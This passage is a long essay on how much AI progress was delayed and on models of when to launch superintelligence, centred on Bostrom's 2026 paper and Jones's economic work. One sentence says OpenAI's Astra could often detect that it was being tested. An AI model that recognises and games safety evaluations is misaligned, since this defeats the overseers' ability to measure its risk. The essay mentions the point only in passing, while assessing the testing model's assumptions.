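Minsky had advised on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose computer, HAL, can hold a conversation, read lips and plan a murder. In a 2001 talk, *It's 2001. Where Is HAL?*, he asked why nobody had built such a machine. He thought the field had followed the wrong fashions, including neural networks, genetic algorithms (which improve programs by a process like natural selection) and simple robots. He also thought too few people were working on common sense, which includes everyday knowledge such as that you can pull something with a string but not push it, or that people get wet in the rain.

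Minsky agreed that the field had wasted years, but he thought it had given neural networks too much attention. Douglas Lenat tested something close to Minsky's alternative with Cyc, a project he began in 1984 to write down common sense as explicit rules. His staff continued for about forty years and entered many millions of rules. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never came close to HAL. Language models picked up a great deal of common sense from text without anyone entering it as rules.

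That is strong evidence against Minsky's choice of method, though not against every way of studying common sense. It is also hard to blame anyone for the slow years, because in 2001 one of the field's founders, with fifty years of experience, thought the approach that would succeed eleven years later was a distraction.

### Could someone have trained AlexNet in 1997?

The network that persuaded most of the field was AlexNet, which Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered in a 2012 contest to recognise objects in photographs. The right answer was among its five guesses 85% of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner. The amount of computing it needed is fairly easy to estimate. For each image, AlexNet performed about 0.7 billion multiplications, each with an addition, or 1.4 billion operations. Passing the error back through the network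 roughly tripled this. Krizhevsky's team ran through 1.2 million images about 90 times, so the total was:

1.4 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.5 × 10^17 operations

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) gives almost the same figure for AlexNet, 4.7 × 10^17 operations. The world's fastest computer in 1997 was ASCI Red, which the US government had built for about $50 million to simulate nuclear weapons. It could perform about 10^12 operations a second. If we round AlexNet's total up to 5 × 10^17, ASCI Red would have needed 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. Krizhevsky's run took five to six days in 2012, on two gaming cards that cost about $500 each.

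So in the narrowest sense, AlexNet was possible fifteen years earlier. But the run would have taken six days only if thousands of processors never had to wait for one another. At a third of full speed, it would have taken more than two weeks, and researchers rarely get a new network right on the first attempt. Thirty attempts would have occupied the best computer in the world for well over a year.

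Other things were missing too. The table gives rough estimates of what it would have taken to supply them early.

| Missing in 1997 | When it arrived | What an earlier version would have taken |
|---|---|---|
| More than a million labelled photographs | 2009, with ImageNet | Two or three years. Scanning 1.2 million prints at one a minute is ten years' work for one person, or one year's for ten, before any labelling |
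| Software for training on graphics chips | Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006 | About a year to write equivalent software for a supercomputer |
| Training tricks | Mostly 2009 to 2012 | Perhaps several years. Each is a few lines of code, but finding them takes many trial runs |
| A reason to spend the money | 2012, with AlexNet's result | Impossible to estimate, because the result was the reason |

The training tricks mattered a great deal. In one test, Krizhevsky's team found that a simpler type of artificial neuron let a small network learn six times as fast. With the older neurons, a two-week training run on ASCI Red might have taken three months. Another trick, called dropout, switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't just memorise its examples.

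The history of ImageNet, the image collection behind the contest, shows why the data took so long. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton planned to have students check images from Google's image search, and calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service for hiring people online to do small tasks, cut this to two years. A mentor told Li she had taken the idea "way too far". The neural network was the least novel part. LeCun had published one with a similar design in 1998, with 60,000 adjustable numbers to AlexNet's 60 million.

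The hardware was ready first, which supports the view that several parts were missing. In 2003 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple desktop computers, at a cost of about $5 million, and reached ten times the speed of ASCI Red. A tenth of that cluster, for about $500,000, could in principle have trained AlexNet in six days. Images could be found through Google's image search, which opened in 2001. The contest used only a tenth of ImageNet's 14 million images, so even at the Princeton students' pace a team could have labelled enough in about two years. Someone who knew exactly what to build could therefore have had AlexNet by about 2003. The large jump in 2012 came partly from this unused computing power.

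Nobody knew then that neural networks would outperform other methods when trained on much more data. In the 1990s other methods did about as well on the small data sets available, and they were easier to analyse. A funder in 2003 would have had to pay for a large collection of photographs, which most experts considered pointless, to train a type of network most of them considered outdated.

### Where computing power does bind

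There was much less room to develop large language models sooner. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI developed the first version of ChatGPT, took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly 600,000 times as many as AlexNet. ASCI Red would have needed 10,000 years to train it. The fastest computer at the end of 2010 would have needed almost four years at full speed, and the fastest at the end of 2012 about seven months. More funding for neural networks in 1990, however large, would not have made GPT-3 easy to train on a 2010 computer unless it had also sped up the chip industry.

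Better methods can partly make up for slower computers. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every eight months as researchers improve their techniques. Four more years of such improvements would cut GPT-3's requirement by a factor of 64, and the 2010 computer could then have trained it in about three weeks. So in principle a person sent back from 2024 with the right instructions could have built something like GPT-3 in 2010. But real researchers had to discover those instructions by running thousands of experiments, which cheap computing made possible, so slow computers also delayed the discovery of better methods.

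The most important of those ideas was the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It lets a model process a whole passage of text in parallel, which suits graphics chips. Researchers could have developed it somewhat earlier, but they would have had less reason to look for it before such chips were common.

### Did language models send AI down the wrong path?

Some critics think the field is wasting years now. In a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, François Chollet, who created the ARC test of abstract reasoning, estimated that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said its success had prompted the leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and the excitement about language models had drawn money and talent away from everything else. LeCun has called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level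 AI. He thinks a machine needs to learn how the physical world works, which it can't do well from text. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from all their text.

Chollet's first complaint has some basis. OpenAI, which had held back GPT-2 for only nine months, never published the design of GPT-4. But secrecy hasn't kept rivals behind for long enough to explain a five-year delay. Four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for building a comparable one.

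Chollet's complaint about money and talent is harder to test, but results on his own benchmark, ARC, count against it. In 2024 he regarded ARC as evidence that language models could not adapt to unfamiliar problems. That December, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason, scored 76% within the test's cost limit, and Chollet acknowledged that this was a real advance. Later models have nearly solved that version of the test and have made rapid progress on harder ones.

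The results of 2026 count more strongly against the claim that language models are a dead end. OpenAI's research agents are built on language models, and so is the AI that METR credits with most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Even if LeCun is right that human-level AI needs a different design, language models may still help researchers find it sooner, which would make them hard to call a dead end.

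None of this refutes LeCun's narrower claim. The agents' successes are mainly in software and mathematics, where text is plentiful and a computer can check many of the answers, and progress there doesn't show that a machine understands the physical world. An equally large investment in his approach might also have achieved more by now. Nobody has made that investment, so neither the critics nor their opponents can show whether the field lost time.

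### How many years?

For image recognition, the evidence supports an avoidable delay of three to nine years. The three-year estimate starts in 2009, when ImageNet and programmable graphics chips were both available, and ends in 2012. The nine-year estimate starts in 2003 and assumes someone knew in advance that the idea would work. For language models, the range is three to eight years, because GPT-3 appeared three years after the transformer and eight years after the fastest computer at the time could first have trained it within a year.

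The two delays overlap, since an earlier AlexNet would have helped language models mainly by attracting money sooner. A total delay of three to ten years is therefore a reasonable estimate, and the lower half of that range is more likely because it assumes less foresight. A delay of several decades is much harder to defend, because although neglect may have delayed small neural networks by ten years or more, large ones still needed chips developed for video games and photographs that people had put on the web for other reasons.

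That dependence on other industries is also the main reason to doubt the upper limit. Bell Labs was designing special chips for neural networks by the early 1990s. If the approach had been popular then, companies might have built fast, cheap versions long before Nvidia adapted its gaming cards, and ten years would be an underestimate. But popularity could also have attracted the kind of investment that expert systems received in the 1980s, followed by the same disappointment, because the networks people could afford then would have been too small to justify the investment.

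## What delay costs people now alive

According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If AI research lost three to ten years, and this delayed cures for disease and ageing by as long, it could eventually lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. Nobody can get those years back, but the risk of more deaths also counts against choosing any further delay. Bostrom tries to work out in detail how long a delay could still be worth it.

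Nick Bostrom is better known for warning about superintelligence, as in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the new paper he takes the person-affecting view, deliberately leaving out future generations to see what follows from the interests of existing people alone. When readers objected, he said he would not defend this as the correct view, all things considered. His results therefore show only when existing people would want superintelligence for their own sake, not when humanity should build it.

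### Surgery for a fatal condition

Some critics have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison fails because a person who declines to play Russian roulette walks away healthy, whereas everyone now alive is already on course to die. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

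He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but the patient can expect to live for only months. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Waiting can make sense if, for example, a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

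Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let *m* be a person's chance of dying per year and *q* their quality of life, with a subscript 0 for life before the launch and 1 for life after a successful one. If the chance of dying never changes, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so never launching gives each person *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years. Launching gives *q*₁/*m*₁ years if it goes well and nothing if it kills everyone, which happens with probability *x*. On average, launching gives people more if:

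*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If quality of life stays the same, the break-even chance of superintelligence killing everyone is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At that risk, the remaining 1-in-35 chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 40 years, the same as without superintelligence. At any lower risk, launching it raises life expectancy, even if it will probably kill everyone.

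With a smaller gain of 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold drops to 33%. It rises to 67% if life afterwards is also twice as good. Bostrom notes that some people would consider a one-in-ten risk wildly irresponsible, and even 33% is more than three times that.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Safety research might make a later launch less dangerous, so Bostrom next asks when to launch. Suppose the risk today is 50% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 55%. But in Bostrom's model one person in 40 dies during that year, and half of those people would have survived a launch, so the wait costs about 1.25 percentage points. Waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it and costs more people who would have survived. The two effects balance, and it is time to launch, when the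 risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

Here *k* is the rate at which the risk declines. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. A risk of 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to the threshold. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%. A 50% risk is already below that, so people facing it should launch at once.

The table shows some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One entry differs from the published version, which gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. A reader found that Bostrom's formula gives 31.4 years.

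| Risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is slow, people die during the wait while the launch gets hardly any safer, and if it is fast, most of the danger is gone within a year or two. The formula gives the longest waits for rates of progress in between. For a starting risk of 50%, it gives no wait if the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year, and the longest wait, nearly ten years, if it falls by about 8% a year.

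Pessimism about safety research can therefore be a reason to hurry. Under the model, it can also be best to launch before superintelligence is safe. In the case with the 31-year wait, the launch still has a 69% chance of killing everyone, but by then waiting another year would do more harm than good.

The assumption that everyone has the same chance of dying every year greatly affects the result. A rate of one in 40 means 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, more than three times the actual 62 million. Most deaths come late in life, so far fewer people would die during a delay of a few years than the model assumes. With the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, the best time to launch under the same formula is when the risk is about 6%, instead of 19%. A starting risk of 50% would then justify waiting roughly fifteen to twenty years, allowing for the death rate to rise as the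 same people age. Bostrom's method can handle this correction, but it removes much of the case for launching within a decade.

### Impatience, caution and a better life

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three ways. He adds a discount rate of 3% a year, so a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. He assumes life after superintelligence is twice as good as life before it. He also adds risk aversion, because few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

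He models this with a formula from health economics in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. With his middle setting, a life twice as long is worth only 1.67 times as much, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of winning before accepting that bet.

The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The middle column applies Bostrom's formulas to a case where safety never improves, so the choice is again between now and never.

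| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching | Wait if a 50% risk falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 97% | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years |
| And life afterwards twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| And risk aversion | 61% | 8.4 years |

Discounting has the largest effect on the now-or-never choice because most of the gain in the simple model comes from distant centuries. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as one of 40. A person who cares mainly about the next few decades has little reason to risk them for a chance to live into the 25th century.

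Discounting can also favor a shorter wait. If life will be much better after the launch, impatient people want it to come soon. If life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% shortens the wait from 6.7 years to 5.7.

Improving life after the launch has a limited effect on the timing. If that life were infinitely good, people facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year would still wait about three and a half years. They would care only about living to enjoy it, and during those years the added safety from waiting outweighs both the chance of dying before the launch and their preference for benefits that come sooner.

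### Reach AGI quickly, then pause

So far the model has treated superintelligence as available today. In a fuller version, Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. In the first, before AGI exists, safety researchers have only weaker systems to study. The second is a deliberate pause between having AGI and using it widely. Researchers can then test the real system, and it may help them with their work, so Bostrom assumes that safety improves quickly at first and then more slowly. In his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about the first four months of the pause, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the next five years, and 2% after that.

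On these numbers, the risk falls by nearly half in the first sixteen months of the pause. It then falls by 5% a year, so another five years would remove less than a quarter of what is left. In many of the scenarios, the best pause therefore lasts almost exactly sixteen months, until the fast progress ends.

If safety improves fastest once AGI exists, it can also be better to reach AGI sooner. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then. If development isn't sped up, people get AGI after five years, pause for sixteen months and launch at a risk of 20%. If they could have AGI immediately, the best choice in the model is to take it, pause for the same sixteen months and launch at a risk of 26%.

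Hurrying in this example saves five years and adds six percentage points to the risk of extinction. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people die in five years. With a population of 8 billion, the added risk amounts to about 480 million expected deaths, so hurrying is the worse choice if only deaths count. Hurrying comes out ahead in the model because the model assumes a death rate three times the real one and places value on having a better life five years earlier. The model also assumes a burst of safety progress after AGI, but how much safety research can achieve at each stage is a separate empirical question.

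People lose much less by waiting to release an existing AGI if other medicine has already cut death rates to the level of a healthy 20-year-old. For a 50% risk, the best pause then grows from sixteen months to just over six years, and to about fifteen years if people also discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

People might want to wait longer for AGI once they could see a breakthrough in slowing ageing coming. If age-related decline were certain to slow by 90% in five years' time, people would lose about as much life by waiting fifty years as they would now by waiting ten. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in the risk of death around the arrival of AGI would more likely be an increase, which would make the best pause shorter. His reason is that weaker AI could help people make biological weapons or start wars well before new medicines got through their trials.

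In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe has an 80% chance of failing each test. People launch the system early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. These results assume that a dangerous system can't detect that it is being tested, but OpenAI's Astra often could.

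Bostrom does not recommend any particular policy, and he lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire. For example, it might come too early and discredit later calls for caution, or it might become a permanent ban. He is most favourable to a leading developer using some of its lead over rivals to pause, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. He notes that these leads are currently only a few months, much shorter than the sixteen-month pause that is often optimal in his model.

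### Why the old, sick and poor should want it sooner

The best launch date varies widely with age. If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the simple model implies that an 80-year-old with eight years left should accept any risk up to 54%, and so should want to launch at once. A 20-year-old with sixty years left should wait almost thirteen years, until the risk is 13%.

Even this understates how long the young can wait. Bostrom assumes that after superintelligence people would die at the rate healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now, so a successful launch would hardly reduce those 20-year-olds' chance of dying in the next year. Until they are much older, they lose almost nothing by waiting, apart from the better life they might be missing.

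People whose lives are hard also have less to lose and more to gain. Many moral philosophers think policy should give extra weight to the worst off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues this view favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would benefit most, and the old and sick can't wait for better odds. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

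The argument could reverse if a long life already counts as good fortune. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond 70 is not much better than reaching it. The old then have little to gain from an early launch and the young could lose the years everyone hopes for, so the best launch date is considerably later.

Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now often means illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that a 300th year would be worth as much as a 30th.

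The poor's case for speed also depends on whether the treatments would reach them. A reader pointed out that Bostrom's calculations give everyone the longer life. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. That example is extreme, but most people with hepatitis C were still untreated years after a cure existed. A poor person who expects to wait decades for the benefits while facing the danger immediately has much less reason to favor speed.

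### Would anyone take the 97% gamble?

The 97% threshold attracted a lot of criticism. Bostrom told readers it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable. He said the rule shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the given assumptions, and that he had added the later models because the rule leaves out so much else. That is a fair description of the argument, but his own wording encouraged the misreading. The tables of thresholds are titled "Acceptable AI-risk", and in the abstract he calls even high probabilities of catastrophe "often worth accepting".

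The risk aversion he models doesn't explain why people recoil from the gamble, because on its own, with no discounting, it only lowers the threshold from 97% to 93%. Health economists estimated this risk aversion from people's choices about presumably ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same formula holds for lifespans of centuries. People who would refuse at a 10% risk may place little value on living for a thousand years, or they may care about something the model leaves out.

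One reader proposed a variation that helps show what the simple rule leaves out. Bostrom allows in a footnote that the risk could stand for the share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. The rule would then approve of killing 97% of people at random so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, even though each person would have the same odds as in the original gamble and some people would be left alive to carry on.

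Bostrom answered that killing people differs morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same. He also noted that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives, and some people object to that inequality in itself. Both points are reasonable, but they imply that life expectancy can't decide the matter alone. The first is also weaker for a developer that knows its system has a high chance of killing everyone and launches it anyway, because it would be doing much more than allowing something to happen.

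### If ageing has no cure

The strong preference for an early launch depends on a cure for ageing. Better medicine without rejuvenation would still be valuable, but it would not justify much risk to the people it was meant to help. If a successful launch gave people only 20 more years, the threshold for a risk that falls by 10% a year would drop from 19% to about 6%, and a starting risk of 50% would justify waiting nearly twenty years instead of nine.

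Some readers complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and one thought that assuming a million years would make the model recommend launching immediately in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary but denied that assuming a million years would have that effect in his fuller models. It doesn't in the simple timing model either, where it raises the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because extending an already very long life hardly changes the result.

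Another reader asked why Bostrom never estimates the chance that biotechnology will greatly extend life in the next 20 to 40 years without superintelligence. He calculates that this would make the best launch date considerably later, but his main results assume it won't happen. He replied that such medicine has made slow progress and that weaker AI might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late. That is plausible, but without a probability, readers can't tell how much weight to give his shorter waiting times. A healthy 20-year-old has sixty years in which such a treatment might arrive, so the missing probability could easily determine whether a short or long wait is better for them.

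The model also allows only two outcomes after a launch, long life for everyone or death for everyone. Some readers feared a third, in which the people who control a superintelligence use it to dominate everyone else permanently. A long life in servitude could be worse than an early death, so including this outcome would favour waiting. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. The chance of extinction could then be lower than the chance of losing control, and people could accept a greater risk of losing control.

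### Deciding for everyone else

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery ignores the wishes of the patient, who can refuse the operation, and lets a planner who adds up years of life decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but may still want someone to analyse the options first. Analysts can likewise work out how each choice about AI would serve different interests without settling who should choose. Bostrom expects processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate to determine the outcome, and he hopes to help people nudge those processes.

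That is a good defence of doing the analysis, but it doesn't justify acting on the results. Doctors may not operate on competent adults who refuse, even when surgery would lengthen their lives. A launch would be like operating on 8 billion people without letting anyone opt out. Many of them have religious or cultural objections to seeking immortality, as another reader noted, and children couldn't consent.

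Launching can also benefit people on average while helping the old at the expense of the young. Suppose the risk is 50%, the choice is now or never, people discount the future at 3% and life afterwards is no better than before. Launching then raises the discounted life expectancy of someone with eight years left from about 6 years to 16, but lowers that of someone with sixty years left from 21 years to 16.

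Requiring everyone's consent would rule out a launch at any level of risk, along with most other large public decisions. Governments impose some risks on people who object, such as those from traffic and power stations, and usually justify this by keeping the risks small and giving the public a say. The risks Bostrom considers are far too large to meet the first condition. A launch might still meet the second if voters who understood the odds chose to go ahead, but nobody has asked them.

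### Children and the survival of humanity

Kulveit also argued that ordinary people want things that years of life don't measure, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom does consider people's wishes for their families, but he thinks they roughly cancel out. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake, while a young woman may want an earlier one for her parents' sake.

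They may cancel out if each person cares only about how long their relatives live, but this is less clear if people care about how their relatives' lives go. Many parents would think it much worse for a child to die at five than for a grandparent to die at 85, and would not accept the child's death to prevent the grandparent's.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, was harsher. He called it "deeply sociopathic" to care about one's own survival and be indifferent to killing others, and said he saw the paper's moral view in much the same way. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have gambled everything on faint chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

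His charge of selfishness is unfair, since Bostrom gives every living person's interests the same weight as his own. The historical example is harder to answer. Under a strict person-affecting view, the billions of people who would never have been born don't count as a loss, and few people can accept that when they are among them.

Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold. Another commenter supported him, noting that birth rates are falling and people save little for the distant future. Habryka pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change many decades ahead. He also distinguished between caring about future people less than present ones, as most of us probably do, and not caring at all whether humanity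 survives, which is the attitude built into the models.

If people now alive care even a little about humanity's survival, the best time to launch superintelligence can be years later. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran its simple model, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make later generations more likely to exist. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait grew from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considered.

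The method is crude, because the 10% is a guess and in some cases the sacrifice adds very little safety. But near the best date for existing people, waiting a few more years harms them little and can still greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom's short waiting times can therefore easily become longer, even for readers who care mostly about people now alive.

Bostrom originally planned to also work out the best timing for reducing existential risk, but he left this out to keep the paper from growing longer and said he might never return to it. He had taken the impersonal view in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), arguing that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made humanity more likely to survive.

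## Growth, extinction risk and future generations

Bostrom's 2026 model includes wealth only as part of a better quality of life and leaves out people not yet born. Changing either assumption can alter the best pace a great deal, and not always in the expected direction.

### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

Stanford economist Charles Jones studies the trade-off between wealth and survival in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). He imagines a planner who decides how many years to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, but carries a small chance of killing everyone. If humanity survives until the planner stops, people keep their higher standard of living permanently.

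If consumption grows at rate *g* and the yearly risk of extinction is *δ*, the planner picks the number of years *T* that maximises:

*e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀ × *e*^(*gT*))

The first part is the chance that humanity survives, and the second is how well off the survivors are. Jones measures well-being with a formula that economists often use:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*), or *ū* + log *c* when *γ* = 1

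Here *c* is consumption, with today's American average set to 1. The constant *ū* reflects how much people value being alive, with the well-being of being dead set to zero, and *γ* sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. When *γ* is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When *γ* is 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before.

The planner should stop once a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* years of consumption, where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. By standard estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption, so the planner starts at a ratio of 6. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the planner should stop at 10, because a 1% chance of losing a year of life worth ten years' consumption exactly cancels out a 10% rise in consumption.

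With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + log *c*. It reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With *γ* at 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%, so the planner stops after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. With *γ* at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

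The answers differ so much because log utility has no upper limit. When *γ* is 2, an average American's well-being is 6 and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would improve life by only a sixth, which isn't worth much risk. Macroeconomists usually put *γ* between 1 and 2, and the answers change most near 1. At 1.5, Jones's formulas give about eight years of AI use and an 8% risk of extinction.

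The planner's willingness to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. Well-being rises from 6 to 10 in that case, but multiplying 10 by the two-thirds chance of survival gives 6.7. The expected improvement is only 12%, and a modest error could erase it. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point falls to 5, which is below the starting level of 6, so the planner should never start, whatever the value of *γ*. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

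These results are for the average American. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and so would accept more risk. With log utility and a 2% yearly risk, his formulas imply that anyone who consumes less than about $15,000 a year would still want to use the AI, which includes most of the world's population. A planner who gave everyone on Earth equal weight might therefore use the AI even if a planner who considered only Americans would not, provided the growth reached the poor.

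### When AI also prevents deaths

In a second model, the planner either adopts AI and faces a one-time risk of extinction or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may also halve. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner should accept.

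| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite wealth, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

For a planner with *γ* at 2 or 3, the case for speed is almost entirely medical. Halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth, because extra years of life don't lose value as they accumulate the way extra dollars do. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, which together with the 1% death rate is like counting on 50 more years. Halving the death rate raises this to 67 years. Giving up a quarter of 67 years leaves 50, so that change alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction.

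Jones finds that a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk if AI brings only wealth, but more if AI also halves the death rate. In the first case, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discounting disappears. In the second, it rises to 91%, even with *γ* at 3, when he reduces the discounting so that the planner counts on 182 years without AI and 2,000 with it.

Part of this comes from Jones's assumption that birth rates stay the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. When he fixes the number of births instead, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to double life expectancy. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he notes that many people would disagree.

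The larger problem is that the planner can only choose between AI now and no AI ever. A very patient planner would lose little by waiting fifty years if the same longer lives were then available at a much lower risk. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and that calculations like his apply only after that.

### How much should a country spend on safety?

Even if AI development continues, people can spend money to make it less dangerous. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares such spending with the response to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

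In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. If they also care about one future generation as large as their own, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

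Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk, so his figures are better evidence for spending more than countries do now than for any particular amount. It's hard to imagine safety researchers making good use of 15.8% of American GDP, or about $4.5 trillion a year.

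Jones doesn't say what this means for the pace of AI, but the spending can be expressed as a delay. In an economy growing by 10% a year, being 1.7 years behind schedule also lowers income by 15.8%. By his reasoning, people should be willing to stay that far behind for a decade if the delay reduced the risk as much as the spending would.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a wider range of outcomes. "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction. They think AI that can do every job would let the economy grow as fast as its stock of computing power, at 20% to 30% a year by their estimate. They also expect people to hand over the important decisions to AI, because firms that insisted on slow human judgement would lose to those that didn't. The result is abundance if the AI's goals fit human flourishing. Otherwise, extinction could come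 immediately or much later, for example when the AI gains a new ability, so a few good years after the launch would not prove that the danger had passed.

A realistically risk-averse planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would give up a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and may prefer never to build such an AI if some of the risk can't be removed. This preference reverses only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the planner sacrifices a lot for safety. Their agreement with Jones adds less support than it seems to, because both results depend on the assumption that wealth can improve a life only so much.

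### Ten million years of delay

The impersonal view also counts people who might never exist. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed. If humanity could one day settle other galaxies, each second of delay means about 10^14 fewer human lives by his lower estimate. That is a reason to hurry, but a future that large also makes extinction far worse.

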